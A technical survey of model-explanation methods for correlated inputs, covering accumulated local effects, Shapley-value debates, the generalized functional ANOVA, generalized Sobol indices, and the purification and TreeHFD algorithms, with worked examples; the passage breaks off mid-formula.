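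A linear regression with product terms gave the worst results on the Boston data, although it had the highest R² on the test data (0.92). Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots increased the squared error by about 220, while the variance of the prices was 84. When Borgonovo and colleagues instead took the other inputs into account in generating new values, the increase fell to 0.72. A second method of generating these values gave an increase of 54, so even the corrected value depends heavily on how an analyst models the relationships among the inputs.

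Realistic replacement values also change what the measure means. In the ten-input test, the true importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the function is still 1. Because little about x₁ remains uncertain once x₂ is known, two important inputs that are near-copies of each other can both appear unimportant. Hooker and Mentch found similar reductions when they dropped an input and refitted the model, because the remaining input provides most of the same information. They recommend removing or shuffling correlated inputs in pairs as well as individually.

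### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both extrapolation and the mixing of correlated effects. For a smooth function, the ALE main effect of xⱼ is

ALEⱼ(xⱼ) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = z] dz − constant

where the integral runs from about the lowest observed value up to xⱼ, and the constant makes the effect average to zero. The derivative measures how the output responds to a small change in xⱼ alone. The formula averages this response over realistic values of the other inputs, then adds up the averages along the range of xⱼ.

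To estimate the curve, we divide the range of xⱼ into intervals that contain similar numbers of data points. As in SAILS, we move each point's xⱼ from one end of its interval to the other and record the change in the prediction. We then average these changes within each interval and add up the averages from left to right.

Taking differences between predictions keeps the effects of correlated inputs from mixing. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂² and the inputs are strongly correlated. The conditional average of the predictions at a given x₁ includes the average of x₂², which also changes with x₁. Subtracting two predictions with the same x₂ cancels the x₂² term and leaves only the change in x₁.

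Apley tested this function with 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁. A decision tree with 100 leaves gave accurate ALE curves, but its partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values because it included predictions from the corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, which had no data. The conditional averages for x₁ and x₂ were nearly identical, each combining the effects of both variables.

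In a second test, Apley added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 simulated data sets. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. With n data points, ALE needs 2n model evaluations for a main effect, regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence at 50 values needs 50n. For a model of income fitted to data on 30,162 people, an ALE plot of the interaction between age and working hours took 15 seconds, while the partial dependence plot took about 35 minutes, even on a coarser grid. The two plots were nearly identical for this model, so extrapolation does not always make a visible difference.

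For f = x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.5, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.5z when x₁ = z. Integrating gives 0.25x₁² plus a constant, and centring gives an ALE main effect of 0.25(x₁² − 1). Apley's printed formula for this example would give 0.5(x₁² − 1), which is the conditional main effect and does not follow from the definition of ALE.

ALE defines the interaction similarly, by integrating the mixed second derivative over both inputs and then subtracting the ALE main effects of the result. Here the mixed derivative is 1, and the interaction is x₁x₂ − 0.25x₁² − 0.25x₂².

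| Method | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Interaction | Average of the interaction given x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, inputs drawn independently | 0 | 0 | x₁x₂ | 0.5x₁² |
| Conditional recursion | 0.5 | 0.5(x₁² − 1) | x₁x₂ − 0.5x₁² − 0.5x₂² + 0.5 | −0.125(x₁² − 1) |
| ALE | 0.5 | 0.25(x₁² − 1) | x₁x₂ − 0.25x₁² − 0.25x₂² | 0.1875(x₁² − 1) |

The last column uses the real, correlated distribution. None of its entries is zero, so none of these interactions is orthogonal to every function of x₁. For ALE, the product of the main effect of x₁ and the interaction averages about 0.09. The variances of the three ALE components add up to 0.81, but the function's variance is 1.25, so we cannot use them as shares of the variance.

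ALE replaces orthogonality with a weaker property, which is that applying ALE to one of its own components returns only that component. For example, the derivative of the ALE interaction with respect to x₁ is x₂ − 0.5x₁, which averages to zero at every x₁, so the interaction has no ALE main effect. ALE also recovers additive functions exactly, whatever the correlation, and Iwasawa and Matsumori show that it agrees with the ordinary decomposition when the inputs are independent.

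An ALE curve can be misleading if we read it as the effect of changing x₁ for one case. In the example, f is a straight line in x₁ for any fixed x₂, but the ALE curve is U-shaped. Low values of x₁ tend to occur with negative x₂, where increasing x₁ lowers the output, and high values tend to occur with positive x₂, where it raises the output. ALE joins these local slopes into one curve. Apley thinks the choice between this curve and the flat partial dependence line makes little practical difference, since neither should be read without the two-input surface when the interaction is strong.

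ALE also depends on the grid. If the intervals are wide, moving a point to the end of its interval can still take it outside the data, and if they are narrow, each average uses few points. For two correlated inputs, many grid cells may contain no data. Borgonovo and colleagues built an importance measure from squared ALE differences, and in the ten-input test its values and ranking were far from the truth. Good curves for single inputs therefore do not guarantee a good importance measure.

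### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice of average as a choice between two aims. Averaging over the other inputs without regard to the values of the fixed ones is "true to the model", because it describes how the function responds to its inputs. Conditional averaging is "true to the data", because it also accounts for the dependence between inputs. Most of this debate concerns Shapley values, but it involves the same two averages.

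In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a simple function, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, to argue that an explanation should describe the model itself. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. The function ignores x₂, but its conditional average given x₂ is x₂ because the inputs are equal. The conditional recursion therefore gives the unused input a main effect of x₂ − ½, while partial dependence gives it none. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for models of the time until an event, such as death, in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*.

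Janzing and colleagues argue from causation. A person's characteristics may affect one another, but the values we enter into a program are separate from those characteristics. We can change one entry without changing the rest, and the output changes only if the program uses that entry. To find out what the program does, we should therefore average over the other entries without conditioning on the one we changed.

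Chen and colleagues tested this view with a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's inputs by both kinds of Shapley values, then set up to ten of the top inputs to their average values. Following the ranking that ignored correlations reduced the predicted risk much more. An applicant would want to know which changes lower the predicted risk if the bank's model is fixed, but the test strongly favours that ranking because it changes inputs one at a time and leaves the correlated ones alone, as that ranking assumes. A real applicant who changed one input might change others as well.

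Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that explanations should reflect how a model behaves on realistic data. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a model that returns x₁ and one that returns x₂ give the same output in every real case. Partial dependence still explains them differently, because the models differ at points where x₁ and x₂ are unequal, which never occur.

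Someone could use an explanation that ignores correlations to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to suppress its measured dependence on sex. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data. The explanation that ignored correlations gave sex no importance in the second version, while the conditional explanation was similar for both.

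They also constructed a task with a known answer. Each of 10,000 points had 20 inputs, which in normal cases were all noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of cases, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A program identified these outliers with perfect accuracy, and a correct explanation should give the five deviating inputs the most credit. Explanations that ignored correlations failed to do so in a quarter of cases with very little noise, and in two thirds at the highest noise level. They failed because they combined inputs from different points, which broke the agreement among the inputs and created new outliers. Conditional explanations failed much less often.

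A defender of the first approach could reply that those explanations correctly describe how the program responds to artificial points. The disagreement is about whether an explanation should cover these responses. They are mostly a distraction for a user who asks why a real case was unusual, but an engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails and sends an impossible value is asking about these responses.

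Conditional averaging also helps when the goal is to learn about the world, because a model may use only one of several correlated inputs. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep only a few inputs from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than Shapley values that ignored correlations, because they spread credit across each group. But the researchers did about as well by fitting an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight across correlated inputs, and ignoring correlations in the explanation. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours.

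In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) criticise both approaches because one depends on the model's behaviour at irrelevant points and the other too much on the distribution of the inputs. They propose ignoring correlations but evaluating the model only in the region that contains data. An analyst then has to decide where that region ends, which is difficult when there are many inputs.

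## The generalized decomposition for correlated inputs

The generalized functional ANOVA replaces the conditional recursion, which subtracts some effects twice, with a condition that all the components have to satisfy together.

### A least-squares problem with a constraint

We choose one function g_S for each set S of inputs, including a constant for the empty set, to minimise

E[(f(x) − Σ g_S(x_S))²]

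subject to a constraint for every set S and every strict subset T of S:

E[g_S(x_S) h(x_T)] = 0 for every function h of the inputs in T

This constraint, called hierarchical orthogonality, removes from each component everything that a function of fewer of its inputs could reproduce. The averages use the real distribution of the inputs, including their correlations, so predictions at points that never occur do not affect the result.

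The smallest possible error is zero, because one of the functions may depend on all the inputs. Many ways of splitting f are therefore exact, and the constraint determines which one is chosen. The least-squares criterion matters when an analyst keeps only some components, such as main effects and pairwise interactions.

An equivalent constraint is easier to check. For each input xᵢ in S, f_S must average to zero over the conditional distribution of xᵢ given the other inputs in S. With independent inputs, this is the zero-mean property of the ordinary decomposition.

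The idea goes back to *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products* (1994), in which Stone studied how quickly estimates of a function and its components converge. Ferrere and colleagues credit Huang with making the constraint explicit in 1998. In 2007 Hooker stated the optimisation problem above and named its solution the generalized functional ANOVA.

Model B, the house-price model with an interaction, is small enough to solve by hand. We again assume that 40 per cent of houses are big and well placed, 40 per cent are small and badly placed, and the other two kinds are 10 per cent each. With prices in thousands, the constant is 265, size adds or subtracts 75, and location adds or subtracts 50. The interaction is +10 for the two common kinds of house and −40 for the two rare kinds. Among big houses, four in five get +10 and one in five gets −40, so the interaction averages to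 zero. It also averages to zero among small houses and within each location. If all four kinds were equally common, the interaction would be +25 or −25. The correlation shifts most of the interaction onto the rare houses because the main effects now fit the common ones more closely.

### Which components stay correlated

Hierarchical orthogonality applies only when one component's inputs are a subset of the other's. Three inputs give seven components besides the constant, which form 21 pairs. The constraint makes 12 of these pairs orthogonal, such as f₁ and f₁₂, or f₁₂ and f₁₂₃. The other nine pairs may be correlated. Each consists of two main effects, two interactions that share one input, or a two-way interaction and the main effect of the remaining input.

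Requiring main effects to be uncorrelated with each other would be too strict, because the decomposition could not split x₁ + x₂ into x₁ and x₂ when the two inputs are correlated.

Because main effects can overlap, we cannot compute them one at a time. For two inputs, averaging the decomposition at a fixed x₁ gives

f₁(x₁) = E[f | x₁] − f₀ − E[f₂ | x₁]

The conditional recursion leaves out the last term, the part of x₂'s main effect that x₁ predicts. If we include it, f₁ and f₂ each depend on the other. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) derives the equations for any number of inputs, one for each non-constant component. We have to solve these equations simultaneously.

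### When the solution is unique

Suppose x₂ = x₁ in every case. Then x₁x₂ equals x₁² on the data. The interaction must be zero, because any function of the pair is a function of x₁ alone. But if the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, we can assign the remaining effect, x₁² − 1, to x₁, to x₂, or to both in any proportion. Every choice satisfies the constraint, and more data would not help us decide.

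Suppose a function of two inputs has two solutions. The differences between their terms, d₁(x₁), d₂(x₂) and d₁₂(x₁, x₂), always sum to zero. Since d₁₂ is orthogonal to the other two, it must be zero, so d₁(x₁) = −d₂(x₂). The solutions can therefore differ only if some non-constant function of x₁ always equals a function of x₂. This can happen even if neither input determines the other. For example, if the two inputs always have the same sign, we can treat the sign as an effect of either one.

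A solution may also fail to exist. If functions of x₁ and functions of x₂ can come arbitrarily close to cancelling, the fit may keep improving as main effects with opposite signs grow, without ever reaching a best fit. Existence proofs therefore assume a limit on how strongly the inputs depend on each other.

Stone requires the inputs to lie in a bounded box and their joint density to stay between two positive constants throughout it. This condition excludes normal inputs, whose range is unbounded, and any inputs that leave a corner of the box empty.

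Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, weaken this condition. There must be a constant M > 0 such that, for every division of the inputs into two groups, the joint density is at least M times the product of the two groups' densities. With two inputs, this means we could generate the data by drawing both inputs independently with probability M and from some other joint distribution otherwise. The house data satisfy the condition with M = 0.4, because drawing size and location independently for 40 per cent of houses and matching them for the rest would give the same distribution.

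The condition prevents large components from cancelling. Chastaing and colleagues prove that, for any k components that satisfy the constraint,

E[(Σ f_S)²] ≥ δ^(k−1) Σ E[f_S²], where δ = 1 − √(1 − M)

With independent inputs, M and δ are both 1, and the two sides are equal.

The condition still excludes distributions with regions that are empty only because the inputs are dependent. It also excludes every pair of correlated normal inputs. If the correlation is positive, the ratio of the joint density to the density under independence approaches zero as x₁ increases and x₂ decreases without bound, so no positive M works.

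Il Idrissi and colleagues use two other conditions. The first, "non-perfect functional dependence", is that if we can work out a fact from each of two groups of inputs separately, we can also work it out from the inputs they share. This excludes cases where x₂ = x₁, where inputs always have the same sign, or where a data set contains both a total and all its parts.

The second condition is "non-degenerate stochastic dependence". For every two groups of inputs, we find the highest possible correlation between a function of one group and a function of the other, after removing everything that depends only on the inputs they share. We then build a matrix with a row and a column for each group, ones on the diagonal, and the negatives of these correlations everywhere else. The condition holds if all the eigenvalues of this matrix are positive, which requires that no correlation equals 1 and that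 the correlations are not too strong together.

Two normal inputs satisfy both conditions at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, but three normal inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.5 fail the second. Their matrix entries are −0.5 for two single inputs, about −0.58 for one input and the pair of the other two, and −1/3 for two overlapping pairs, which gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a solution may still exist. In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) derives the exact decomposition of a function of six normal inputs with these correlations.

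| Inputs | Stone | Chastaing and colleagues | Il Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two normal inputs, correlation 0.5 | no | no | yes |
| Three normal inputs, pairwise correlations 0.5 | no | no | no |
| Three fair coins, all equal in 90% of cases and independent in the rest | no | yes | no |
| Sex and pregnancy, with no pregnant men | no | no | yes |
| x₂ = x₁ | no | no | no |

The coins and the two normal inputs show that neither of the two later conditions implies the other. The coins satisfy the condition of Chastaing and colleagues because every combination of outcomes has positive probability. *Multivariate Bernoulli Hoeffding Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) shows that positive probability for every combination is enough for any inputs with finitely many values.

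In the pregnancy example, only three combinations of sex and pregnancy occur, and a constant and two main effects can reproduce any three predictions. The interaction is therefore zero for every model, whatever it would predict for a pregnant man.

When the solution is unique, it is unique only among decompositions that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that a different rule for separating each component from the smaller ones could give a different decomposition.

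### The product of two correlated inputs

Let f = x₁x₂ again, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. The constant term is the mean of f, which is ρ. Conditional on x₁, the mean of x₁x₂ is ρx₁², and the mean of x₂² − 1 is ρ²(x₁² − 1).

Since f treats the inputs alike, we can try the main effects f₁ = a(x₁² − 1) and f₂ = a(x₂² − 1). The equation for f₁ becomes

a(x₁² − 1) = ρ(x₁² − 1) − aρ²(x₁² − 1)

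so a = ρ/(1 + ρ²). The interaction is what remains:

f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − ρ − a(x₁² − 1) − a(x₂² − 1)

The interaction term's average at any fixed x₁ is (ρ − a − aρ²)(x₁² − 1), which is zero, as the constraint requires. With ρ = 0.5, the main effects are 0.4(xᵢ² − 1), compared with 0.5(xᵢ² − 1) from the conditional recursion and 0.25(xᵢ² − 1) from ALE.

The variance of f is 1 + ρ², and the two main effects together have variance 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²). The interaction is orthogonal to both, so its variance is the difference, and its share of the total is

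((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))²

In the table, the share of each main effect includes half of the variance that comes from the correlation between the two main effects.

| ρ | Main effect of x₁ | Share of each main effect | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.275(x₁² − 1) | 15.2% | 69.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4(x₁² − 1) | 32.0% | 36.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.470(x₁² − 1) | 44.1% | 11.7% |
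| 0.9 | 0.497(x₁² − 1) | 49.4% | 1.1% |

The model is the same in every row. An identity explains why its interaction fades:

x₁x₂ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

The first two terms are additive. When the inputs are strongly correlated, x₁ − x₂ is usually small, so the last term contributes little on realistic data. With a threshold of 1 per cent of the variance, the edge between x₁ and x₂ would disappear at correlations above about 0.905.

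For two inputs, the interaction's share of the variance equals the error of the best additive approximation. At ρ = 0.9, an analyst who only needs predictions for similar data can therefore drop the interaction and lose only about 1 per cent of the variance. But at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, the model returns −4 and the additive approximation returns about 3.9. Such a point is extremely rare in the data, but someone who changes x₁ while holding x₂ fixed could easily produce one. An edge's weight is therefore a poor guide to how much the interaction matters when an intervention breaks the correlation.

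The same calculation shows an error in a worked example by Chastaing and colleagues. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated inputs, they give the main effects as x₁ and x₂ and the interaction as x₁x₂ minus its mean. But the average of that interaction at a fixed x₁ depends on x₁, which violates their own constraint. The "analytical" indices they use to check their estimates are therefore not those of the generalized decomposition.

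### Shares of variance that can be negative

Although the variances of correlated components do not add up to the variance of f, their covariances with f do, because f is the sum of its components:

Var(f) = Σ Cov(f_S, f)

Chastaing and colleagues therefore define the generalized Sobol index of S as Cov(f_S, f)/Var(f). The indices add up to 1 and equal the ordinary Sobol indices when the inputs are independent.

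Each covariance has two parts:

Cov(f_S, f) = Var(f_S) + Σ Cov(f_S, f_T)

where the sum runs over the other components. Il Idrissi and colleagues call the first part the structural contribution and the second the correlative contribution. Hierarchical orthogonality makes the covariance zero whenever S contains T or T contains S, so only the remaining sets affect the correlative part.

| Component of Model B | Structural | Correlative | Generalized index |
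|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 43.2% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Location | 19.2% | 17.3% | 36.5% |
| Size and location | 3.1% | 0% | 3.1% |

With only two inputs, the interaction never has a correlative part, because its inputs include those of every other component.

The structural part is never negative, but the correlative part can be negative and can outweigh it. Suppose f = x₁ + 2x₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.8. The components are x₁ and 2x₂, with variances 1 and 4 and covariance −1.6, so f has variance 1.8. The index of x₁ is (1 − 1.6)/1.8, or −33 per cent, and the index of x₂ is (4 − 1.6)/1.8, or 133 per cent.

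The negative index means that x₁ tends to offset the effect of x₂. Without the term x₁, the variance would be 4 instead of 1.8. If the correlation were −0.5, the index of x₁ would be zero, even though the output changes by one unit for every unit of x₁.

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013), in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, distinguish five cases by the size and sign of the two parts. They suggest that an input with a negative index "may not be so significant". The example shows why this reading is risky, and they say that how the split affects the conclusions is an open problem. It is safer to report both parts. Ferrere and colleagues go further and list every covariance between two components in a matrix, divided by the total variance. For the example, the diagonal entries are 0.56 and 2.22, and both off-diagonal entries are −0.89. When there are many components,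 the matrix shows which ones offset each other, but a single correlative total does not.

Negative indices cause problems for interaction graphs. Multiplying the example by a third standard normal input, independent of the other two, gives f = x₃(x₁ + 2x₂). Its only components are the interactions x₁x₃ and 2x₂x₃, and their indices are again −33 and 133 per cent. A graph that draws an edge only when the index exceeds a positive threshold would omit the edge between x₁ and x₃, although the two inputs interact. Structural contributions avoid this problem because they cannot cancel, but here they add up to 278 per cent, so we cannot read them as shares.

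### Perpendicular and oblique projections

Il Idrissi and colleagues describe the decomposition geometrically. Conditional expectation is a perpendicular projection, but the generalized components come from oblique ones. If two axes on a map are not at right angles, we find a point's coordinate on one axis by moving from the point to that axis, parallel to the other. Dropping a perpendicular to each axis would give the wrong coordinates for the point. Similarly, the conditional recursion gives the generalized components of every function only if the inputs are independent.

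To measure dependence, Il Idrissi and colleagues define the dependence effect of S as the variance of the difference between the oblique and perpendicular projections of f onto the space of possible components for S. For the main effect of x₁ in x₁x₂ with ρ = 0.5, the oblique projection is 0.4(x₁² − 1) and the perpendicular projection is 0.5(x₁² − 1). The variance of their difference is 0.02, or 1.6 per cent of the variance of f. At ρ = 0.9, the share is 17.9 per cent.

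They also define a pure interaction effect. To compute it, we keep each input's distribution but make the inputs independent, find the ordinary Sobol index, and multiply it by the variance of f under the original correlated inputs. For x₁x₂, the pure effect of the pair is 100 per cent of the variance at every correlation, while the structural contribution falls to 1.1 per cent at ρ = 0.9. For Model B, the pure effect is 7.1 per cent and the structural contribution is 3.1 per cent.

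The pure effect is therefore better at showing that the model itself has not changed, but it requires the extrapolation that the generalized decomposition avoids. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend the structural and correlative contributions when the dependence is inherent to the phenomenon under study. The pure effects already add up to the variance of f, so pure and dependence effects are not two parts of one total.

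### Does the decomposition get x₁ + x₂ right?

Apley objects that when the inputs are correlated, a functional ANOVA with uncorrelated main effects cannot give the correct main effects of f = x₁ + x₂, which are x₁ and x₂. ALE and partial dependence both recover them.

The objection is valid for decompositions that require all components to be uncorrelated. One way to meet this requirement is the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which removes from each input whatever the earlier inputs predict. For two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, starting with x₁ gives

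x₁ + x₂ = (1 + ρ)x₁ + (x₂ − ρx₁)

The two terms are uncorrelated, but x₁ gets credit for part of the effect of x₂, and the second term is not a function of x₂ alone. Starting with x₂ swaps the roles of the two inputs. Chastaing and colleagues criticise this approach because its results depend on the order of the inputs.

The objection does not apply to the generalized functional ANOVA, which allows correlated main effects. If the inputs have mean zero, then f₁ = x₁, f₂ = x₂ and f₁₂ = 0 satisfy hierarchical orthogonality and add up to f. When the solution is unique, it must be this one, whatever the correlation. Apley notes that the components in Hooker's version need not all be uncorrelated, but does not draw this conclusion.

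The argument also works for larger groups. Suppose f = g + h, where g and h depend on different sets of inputs, which may overlap. We can decompose g using only its own inputs, do the same for h, and add the components. The result satisfies the constraint, so it is the decomposition of f, and two inputs share a component only if they appear together in g or h. Bénard proves a version of this for ensembles of decision trees in which every tree can be written as such a sum. Correlation therefore cannot create an edge between inputs that do not interact, although it can with the conditional recursion. If every combination of inputs remains possible, correlation also cannot remove an edge, but it can make the edge's weight very small.

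For the same reason, an input that the model ignores has no components. Ferrere and colleagues prove this "exclusion property" for binary inputs. So the decomposition gives the answer Janzing and colleagues wanted for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, as long as the two inputs are not exact copies.

Apley's concern matters more when inputs interact. Bénard's test function is sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. It has six standard normal inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.5, two of which have no effect on the output. Although x₃ appears only in the product x₃x₄, its generalized main effect is the U-shaped curve 0.4(x₃² − 1). The curve correctly describes how much of the product an additive function can reproduce on these data but, like the ALE curve for x₁x₂, it does not show the effect of changing the input in a single case.

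Apley also raises two practical objections to Hooker's method. It requires an estimate of the joint density of the inputs, which is hard to obtain when there are many inputs, and it has to solve for all the components at once, whereas ALE can compute each effect separately.

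## Computing the decomposition of a trained model

Several newer algorithms at least partly overcome the two practical difficulties that Apley raised. Two of these algorithms use the fact that decision trees are constant within boxes. Others write the components as sums of known functions, so only the coefficients need to be estimated.

### Purification

If no tree in an ensemble uses more than two inputs, we can store the whole ensemble as tables, one for each pair of inputs. Each table has a row for each interval of one input and a column for each interval of the other. Lengerich and colleagues start from these tables and a weight for each cell that measures how common inputs in that cell are.

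The purification algorithm computes the weighted mean of each row of a two-input table, subtracts it from the row, and adds it to the main effect of the row's input. Then it does the same with the columns. The predictions stay the same because every amount subtracted from the table is added to a main effect. Subtracting the column means can make the row means non-zero again, so the algorithm repeats both steps until all the means are zero. Finally, it moves the mean of each main effect into the constant. If the model has tables for three or more inputs, the algorithm starts with the tables that have the most inputs and moves their means into tables with one input fewer.

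We can run it on Model B, the house-price model with an interaction. Each of the two common kinds of house makes up 40 per cent of the houses, and each of the two rare kinds makes up 10 per cent. The interaction table starts with the full prices, in thousands, and the main effects start at zero.

| Interaction table after | Good, big | Good, small | Bad, big | Bad, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 400 | 200 | 250 | 150 |
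| first row step | 40 | −160 | 80 | −20 |
| first column step | −8 | −112 | 32 | 28 |
| second row step | 20.8 | −83.2 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| second column step | 3.5 | −65.9 | −14.1 | 16.5 |
| many steps | 10 | −40 | −40 | 10 |

The first row step moves 360 for good locations and 170 for bad ones. The first column step moves 48 for big houses and −48 for small ones, but this leaves the rows with means of −28.8 and 28.8. The second row step moves those means, and the second column step moves another 17.28 and −17.28, which raises the size effect from 48 to 65.28. With more steps, the size effect approaches 75 and the table approaches the interaction we found by hand.

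Each step makes an adjustment 60 per cent as large as the one before, because the correlation between size and location is 0.6. A full pass over rows and columns leaves 36 per cent of the error, so after ten passes the size effect is within three dollars of its final value. If all four kinds of house were equally common, one pass would be enough.

Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough whenever the weights are equal along each row or along each column. For other weights, they state that each pass at least halves the remaining amount, so that log₂(M/ε) passes reduce a starting amount M to ε. This bound is too optimistic for strongly correlated inputs. In a 2-by-2 table, a full pass multiplies the remaining amount by the squared correlation, which is more than one half when the correlation exceeds 0.71. If each common cell has 45 per cent of the weight and each rare cell has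 5 per cent, a pass leaves 64 per cent of the remaining amount, and reaching a thousandth of the starting amount takes 16 passes instead of 10, which is still fast. In their tests, nearly all the movement happened in the first pass, but they drew the cell weights at random, which tends not to produce strong correlations.

### How the weights change the effects

The weights for a pair's table only have to describe the joint distribution of the two inputs. An analyst can estimate them by counting the data points in each cell, although many cells may be empty. Lengerich and colleagues compare these counts with equal weights for all cells, and with a mixture of the two that gives empty cells a small weight.

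They applied all three to additive models with interactions that they had trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The strength of the main effects varied considerably with the choice of weights. The paper is inconsistent about whether any effect also changed sign.

In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, which fits main effects before interactions, the effect of age barely depended on the weights. The effect of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that takes part in many interactions, did depend on them, especially near a value of 50. Fitting main effects first therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Purification does not change the predictions, so this roughness must already have been in the interaction tables, where it is harder to see.

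For California house prices, the unpurified table for latitude and longitude had its highest values in the Pacific Ocean. These values came from the separate influences of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and purification removed them.

Purification can also change the conclusions of a simulation study. Wright, Ziegler and König simulated several kinds of joint effect of two genetic variants, and their results seemed to show that random forests are poor at learning interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified the simulated functions and found that the interaction was equally strong in every function that had one. The main effects differed, and were three times as large in the "synergistic" design as in the "interaction only" design. The simulation results therefore suggest that random forests find an interaction more easily when its inputs also have strong main effects.

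The method is less practical for deep trees. A table for three inputs with 256 intervals each has 16.8 million cells, most of which contain no data. For a model that is not made of trees, Lengerich and colleagues suggest first approximating it with a tree-based model, which adds an approximation error.

### Decomposing an ensemble tree by tree

Bénard avoids large tables by decomposing each tree separately. His algorithm, TreeHFD (for Hoeffding functional decomposition), needs the trees and a sample of inputs, but no separate estimate of the input density.

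For each tree, TreeHFD collects all the values at which the tree splits each input and uses them to form a grid. If a tree splits x₁ at three values and x₂ at two, the grid has 4 × 3 = 12 cells. The unknowns are then a constant, four values for the main effect of x₁, three for that of x₂ and twelve for the interaction. TreeHFD chooses them to minimise the sum of two quantities:

- the average squared difference between the tree's prediction and the sum of its components
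- the squares of all the averages that hierarchical orthogonality requires to be zero, such as the average of the interaction within each interval of x₁

Both are quadratic in the unknowns, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem. TreeHFD solves it for each tree and adds up the results. Working tree by tree keeps the grids coarse, whereas a grid made from the splits of all the trees would have far more cells with no data. If a cell is empty, TreeHFD copies the value of the neighbouring cell with the most data.

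Bénard proves that each tree has exactly one decomposition of this form. It has no components for inputs that the tree does not use. An interaction from one tree is orthogonal to that tree's own main effects, but not necessarily to those of another tree, which may split at different values. Orthogonality is therefore approximate for the ensemble, and the error is small if the density varies little within each cell. If the ensemble also predicts the outcome accurately, its components are close to those of the true regression function.

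He also proves that the estimates converge to the exact decomposition of the trees as the sample grows. The proof assumes that TreeHFD includes interactions of every order that the trees can contain. By default it includes only pairwise interactions, so some error can remain however large the sample is.

### TreeHFD on simulated and real data

Bénard first used his test function sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ with six correlated normal inputs. He fitted 100 boosted trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, to 5,000 noisy observations and compared the estimated components with the exact ones. The mean squared errors were 0.01 to 0.02 for the main effects and 0.04 for both interactions. Each exact interaction has a variance of 0.45, so its error is about 9 per cent of its variance. Part of the error comes from the fitted trees, which explained 90 per cent of the outcome's variance when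 95 per cent was possible. With a random forest, the errors for the interactions rose to 0.10 and 0.29.

The comparison method was TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm that computes Shapley values for tree ensembles and also has a version for pairs. Its errors for the interactions, measured against the same exact components, were 0.35 and 0.27. TreeHFD's total error across all components fell from 0.55 with 1,000 observations to 0.14 with 10,000, while TreeSHAP's stayed near 1.2. Although TreeSHAP was not designed to estimate the generalized functional ANOVA, for most components it came closer to that decomposition than to either of the two Shapley-based decompositions it usually targets. Bénard has no theoretical explanation for this.

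On nine real data sets, TreeHFD's main effects and pairwise interactions explained all but 0.1 to 3 per cent of the variance of the boosted trees' predictions. The largest correlation between an interaction and one of its own main effects, ideally zero, ranged from 0.003 to 0.07 for TreeHFD and from 0.13 to 0.9 for TreeSHAP. On the California data, TreeSHAP assigned 16 per cent of the variance to the interaction between longitude and latitude, and TreeHFD assigned 4 per cent. TreeHFD's longitude curve peaked clearly at San Francisco Bay, but the peak was hard to see in the noisier TreeSHAP values.

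TreeHFD needs access to the splits inside the trees, which proprietary software may not provide. Its running time grows linearly with the sample size, but exponentially with tree depth when there are many inputs. For deep forests, Bénard prunes the trees first, so the decomposition describes the pruned forest.

### A formula for categorical inputs

When every input has finitely many categories, we can write down functions that satisfy hierarchical orthogonality without using the structure of the model. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, define one such function for each set S of inputs and each choice z of a category for every input in S, leaving out each input's last category:

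φ(x) = ∏ sᵢ(xᵢ) / p(x_S)

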